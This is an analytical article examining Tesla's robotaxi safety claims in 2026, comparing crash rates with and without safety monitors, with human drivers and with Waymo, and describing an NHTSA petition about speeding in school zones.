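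On July 22 Elluswamy told investors that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents," Compton reported. Elluswamy took this as proof that cars can drive safely without lidar, radar or detailed maps.

Tesla has not defined "notable." Its unmonitored cars had at least six crashes in May and June alone, or at least one for every 63,000 miles, so the word must exclude those. Most people would consider one of the six notable, because a passenger was aboard and the robotaxi had to be towed. The claim also leaves out errors that did not end in contact, such as the missed turns and bad drop-offs that Reuters reporters experienced that spring.

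Elluswamy may have meant that nobody was injured, which was true of the unmonitored cars at the time, as far as the federal data show. But he also said that any reports were "of other actors impacting us when we were stationary," according to Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents*. Two of the six crashes don't fit this description. In Dallas the robotaxi drove into the chain, and in Houston a Tesla operator drove the car into the stump. Tesla had reported both to NHTSA by mid-June, more than a month before the call.

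Even a perfect record over 380,000 miles would prove little. By the rule of three, the highest rate still compatible with zero incidents, at 95 percent confidence, is

3 / 380,000 = one per 127,000 miles.

Live in the Future compared the result with human drivers, using a rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles from a Waymo study. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.06 injury crashes in 380,000 miles and have a 35 percent chance of having none, so zero injuries was a good but unremarkable result.

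Tesla would need about 1.08 million miles without an injury to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was doing better than that human rate, according to the same article. It passed one million miles by September 3, two months sooner than the article had projected. The passenger in Dallas reported an injury the same month.

### Tesla's Robotaxi Safety Report

Tesla published its first Robotaxi Safety Report on October 22. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news brief in Chinese, reports that the robotaxis had driven 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) by October 18 with no injuries, no air bag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Based on police data, the expected figures for human drivers over that distance were nine injury crashes and four air bag deployments.

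This is a far better test than the one in July because Tesla named specific outcomes and had eight times the mileage. If nine injury crashes were expected, the chance of having none by luck would be about 0.01 percent. The corresponding chance for air bag deployments would be about 2 percent. With zero events in 3.1 million miles, the upper limit on the rate of each outcome is about one per million miles.

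But the claim of zero injuries conflicts with Tesla's report to NHTSA about the Dallas pothole incident, which happened before October 18. Tesla might argue that an unconfirmed complaint is not an injury, or that a crash the police don't know about should not be counted in a comparison with police data. Either argument would be reasonable if Tesla stated it next to the claim of zero injuries.

Counting the pothole incident as an injury crash raises the upper limit on the injury crash rate to one per 650,000 miles, which is still below the human rate of one per 360,000 miles.

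The number of injury crashes expected of human drivers matters much more. Nine crashes in 3.1 million miles is 2.9 per million, close to the rate from Waymo's study. Waymo drives in dense city centers, but Live in the Future cited Reuters reporting that several of Tesla's newer zones kept to quieter neighborhoods. If human drivers on Tesla's streets had only half as many injury crashes, the expected number would be 4.5, with about a 6 percent chance of one or none, so Tesla's advantage could plausibly be luck.

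It is also not entirely clear which miles the figure covers. DoNews lists seven cities in Texas, Florida and California, but by October 18 Tesla offered unmonitored rides in only six cities, none in California, where an employee sits behind the wheel. DoNews may be wrong about California, or the total may include some supervised driving. Kothari noted the same ambiguity in Tesla's later announcement of 10 million "autonomous" miles, which did not include a crash count.

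### With and without monitors

Tesla had to report crashes under the same version of NHTSA's order before and after it removed the monitors. This makes the two records easier to compare than most, although almost everything else changed between the two periods.

| | With monitors, to January 2026 | Without monitors, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 15 | 24 |
| Miles | 650,000 | Nearly 2 million |
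| Miles per crash | 43,000 | 83,000 |
| 95 percent range | 26,000 to 77,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |
| Crashes with a reported injury | 2 | 1 |
| Roads | Up to 245 square miles of Austin | A small part of Austin, then all of it, plus zones in five other cities |
| Speeds | City streets, with highways from September 2025 | Mostly city streets; accounts of highway use differ |
| Software | Versions from 2025 and January 2026 | Later versions |
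| Cars | Model Y | Model Y, and the Cybercab from September |

If the crash rate had not changed, there would be about a 4 percent chance that 15 or more of the 39 crashes would fall in the monitored miles, which suggests a real improvement. But the result depends on the mileage estimate. The chance rises to 17 percent with the older estimate of 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, which Fortune (2026) used.

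Some of the differences favor the unmonitored cars. Tesla chose where to remove the monitors and began with a few streets it knew well. Monitored cars had used highways since September 2025. Tesla North reported that unmonitored cars gained access to highways in Austin in June 2026, but Electrek wrote later in the summer that they had not yet used faster routes. A monitor also notices a scraped mirror at once. Without one, Tesla has to detect light contact through the car's sensors or hear about it from someone else, so it may miss a few cases.

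The injury counts are even harder to compare because both people injured in the monitored cars were monitors riding without passengers. If the same crashes had happened without monitors, the cars would have been empty.

Other differences favor the monitored cars. Their monitors could stop them before a collision. The unmonitored cars drove in cities that were new to Tesla, and they depended more on remote drivers when they got stuck because nobody aboard could move to the driver's seat.

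The feared jump in crashes did not happen after the monitors left. A crude estimate based on early ride videos suggested that the 2025 software would have crashed about once every 16,000 miles without monitors. The unmonitored cars crashed about a fifth as often per mile. Better software and easier streets could both explain the difference, and the estimate may have been too pessimistic.

The mileage figures do not support Motorhead's argument that the robotaxis got worse over the summer, which it based on a rise in unmonitored crashes from three a month to nine. Motorhead's own mileage figure, combined with Tesla's running totals, gives roughly 450,000 unmonitored miles in August and a million in September. That is about one crash per 50,000 miles in August and one per 170,000 in September, compared with about one per 57,000 before August. There are too few crashes in any month to establish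 a trend.

Tesla could have compared monitored and unmonitored cars directly by running both with the same software, on the same streets and at the same hours, and recording how often the monitors stepped in. It had both kinds of car in Austin until about August. It has not published such a comparison.

### Waymo as a benchmark

The best independent evidence on driverless cars concerns Waymo. On July 23, 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American auto insurers, published a study of Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

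The researchers spent most of their effort making the crashes comparable. They started with federal reports from 2021 to 2024, covering Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies, and removed hundreds of duplicates. Then they dropped incidents that happened off public roads, happened when the software wasn't engaged, or weren't really crashes. These made up about a quarter of the total.

That left 736 crashes. For each one, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. An air bag deployment counted automatically, but a crash in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene did not. Only 22 percent of the crashes met this standard, including 89 that involved Waymo cars, 64 of them operating without a driver.

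Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles in the period, or about 1.28 per million miles. If that is 68 percent below the human rate, human drivers in the same places had about 4.0 per million. Waymo's cars were also in 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small.

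As a rough comparison, the same human rate would give about eight police-reportable crashes over Tesla's 2 million miles, and Waymo's rate would give between two and three. Tesla had 24 crashes of all kinds, so it would match human drivers if a third of them were serious enough to report. Of the seven crashes in the table, two or three probably were: the lane change that involved another car, the crash that ended in a tow and perhaps the pothole. The same share of all 24 would be between seven and ten. On this small sample, Tesla's cars look about as safe as human drivers and less safe than Waymo's.

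Tesla does better on injuries. If the pothole crash was its only injury crash by mid-October, it had 0.3 injury crashes per million miles, close to the 0.41 that Live in the Future gives for Waymo. But with only one such crash, the true rate could be as high as about 1.8 per million, more than four times Waymo's.

Waymo's own analysis covers more than four times the mileage of the IIHS study. Waymo (2026) reported that over 220 million miles through March 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, 82 percent fewer crashes with an air bag deployment and 94 percent fewer with a serious or fatal injury. In September, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported a slightly better figure for serious crashes. A company's study of its own cars deserves some suspicion, but the IIHS result for injuries is almost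 identical. The two studies are not fully independent, since IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

Tesla has driven far too few miles to support claims about serious harm. In the United States, about 1.2 people die in crashes per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. Lambert reported that Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June, almost 90 times the 3.1 million in Tesla's October report.

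IIHS was much less satisfied with the federal data than with Waymo's cars. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteered enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the current system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

It is also hard to compare these reports with human crashes. People fail to report about half of all crashes, while companies report nearly every qualifying one because breaking the federal order can be costly. On a car with expensive sensors, even a light bump can cause enough damage to require a report. This affects comparisons between companies too. If another driver taps a Waymo car and cracks a lidar unit, Waymo has to report it, but the same tap on a Tesla might cost less than $1,000 to repair and never appear in the data.

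Tesla has partly fixed the mileage problem by publishing weekly figures for each city since October. It does this voluntarily and could stop at any time.

### A petition about school zones

On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened it as DP26010 on October 9, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petition covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis from the 2026 model year.

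Anyone can ask NHTSA to investigate a possible defect. The agency has not found one in this case. Opening the petition means only that it will evaluate the allegation and decide whether to grant the request.

There is little evidence so far that the cars speed in school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, which NHTSA lists as social media reports. The agency's own database has one complaint, which may be the petition itself. NHTSA records no crashes, injuries or deaths. Three videos cannot show how often the cars speed, and each is useful only if it shows the car's speed, the posted limit and whether the school zone was active then.

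The allegation is still worth checking. A car that brakes hard after a one-second delay needs about 86 feet to stop from 30 mph, but about 48 feet from 20 mph, a common school-zone limit. If a child stepped out 60 feet ahead, the car could stop in time at 20 mph but not at 30. Tesla has also signed a statement to Texas that its cars can obey traffic law, which includes school-zone limits.

The question should be easy to settle because Tesla's cars pass schools every weekday, and the company can check their recorded speeds against the posted limits and hours. NHTSA can ask for those records.
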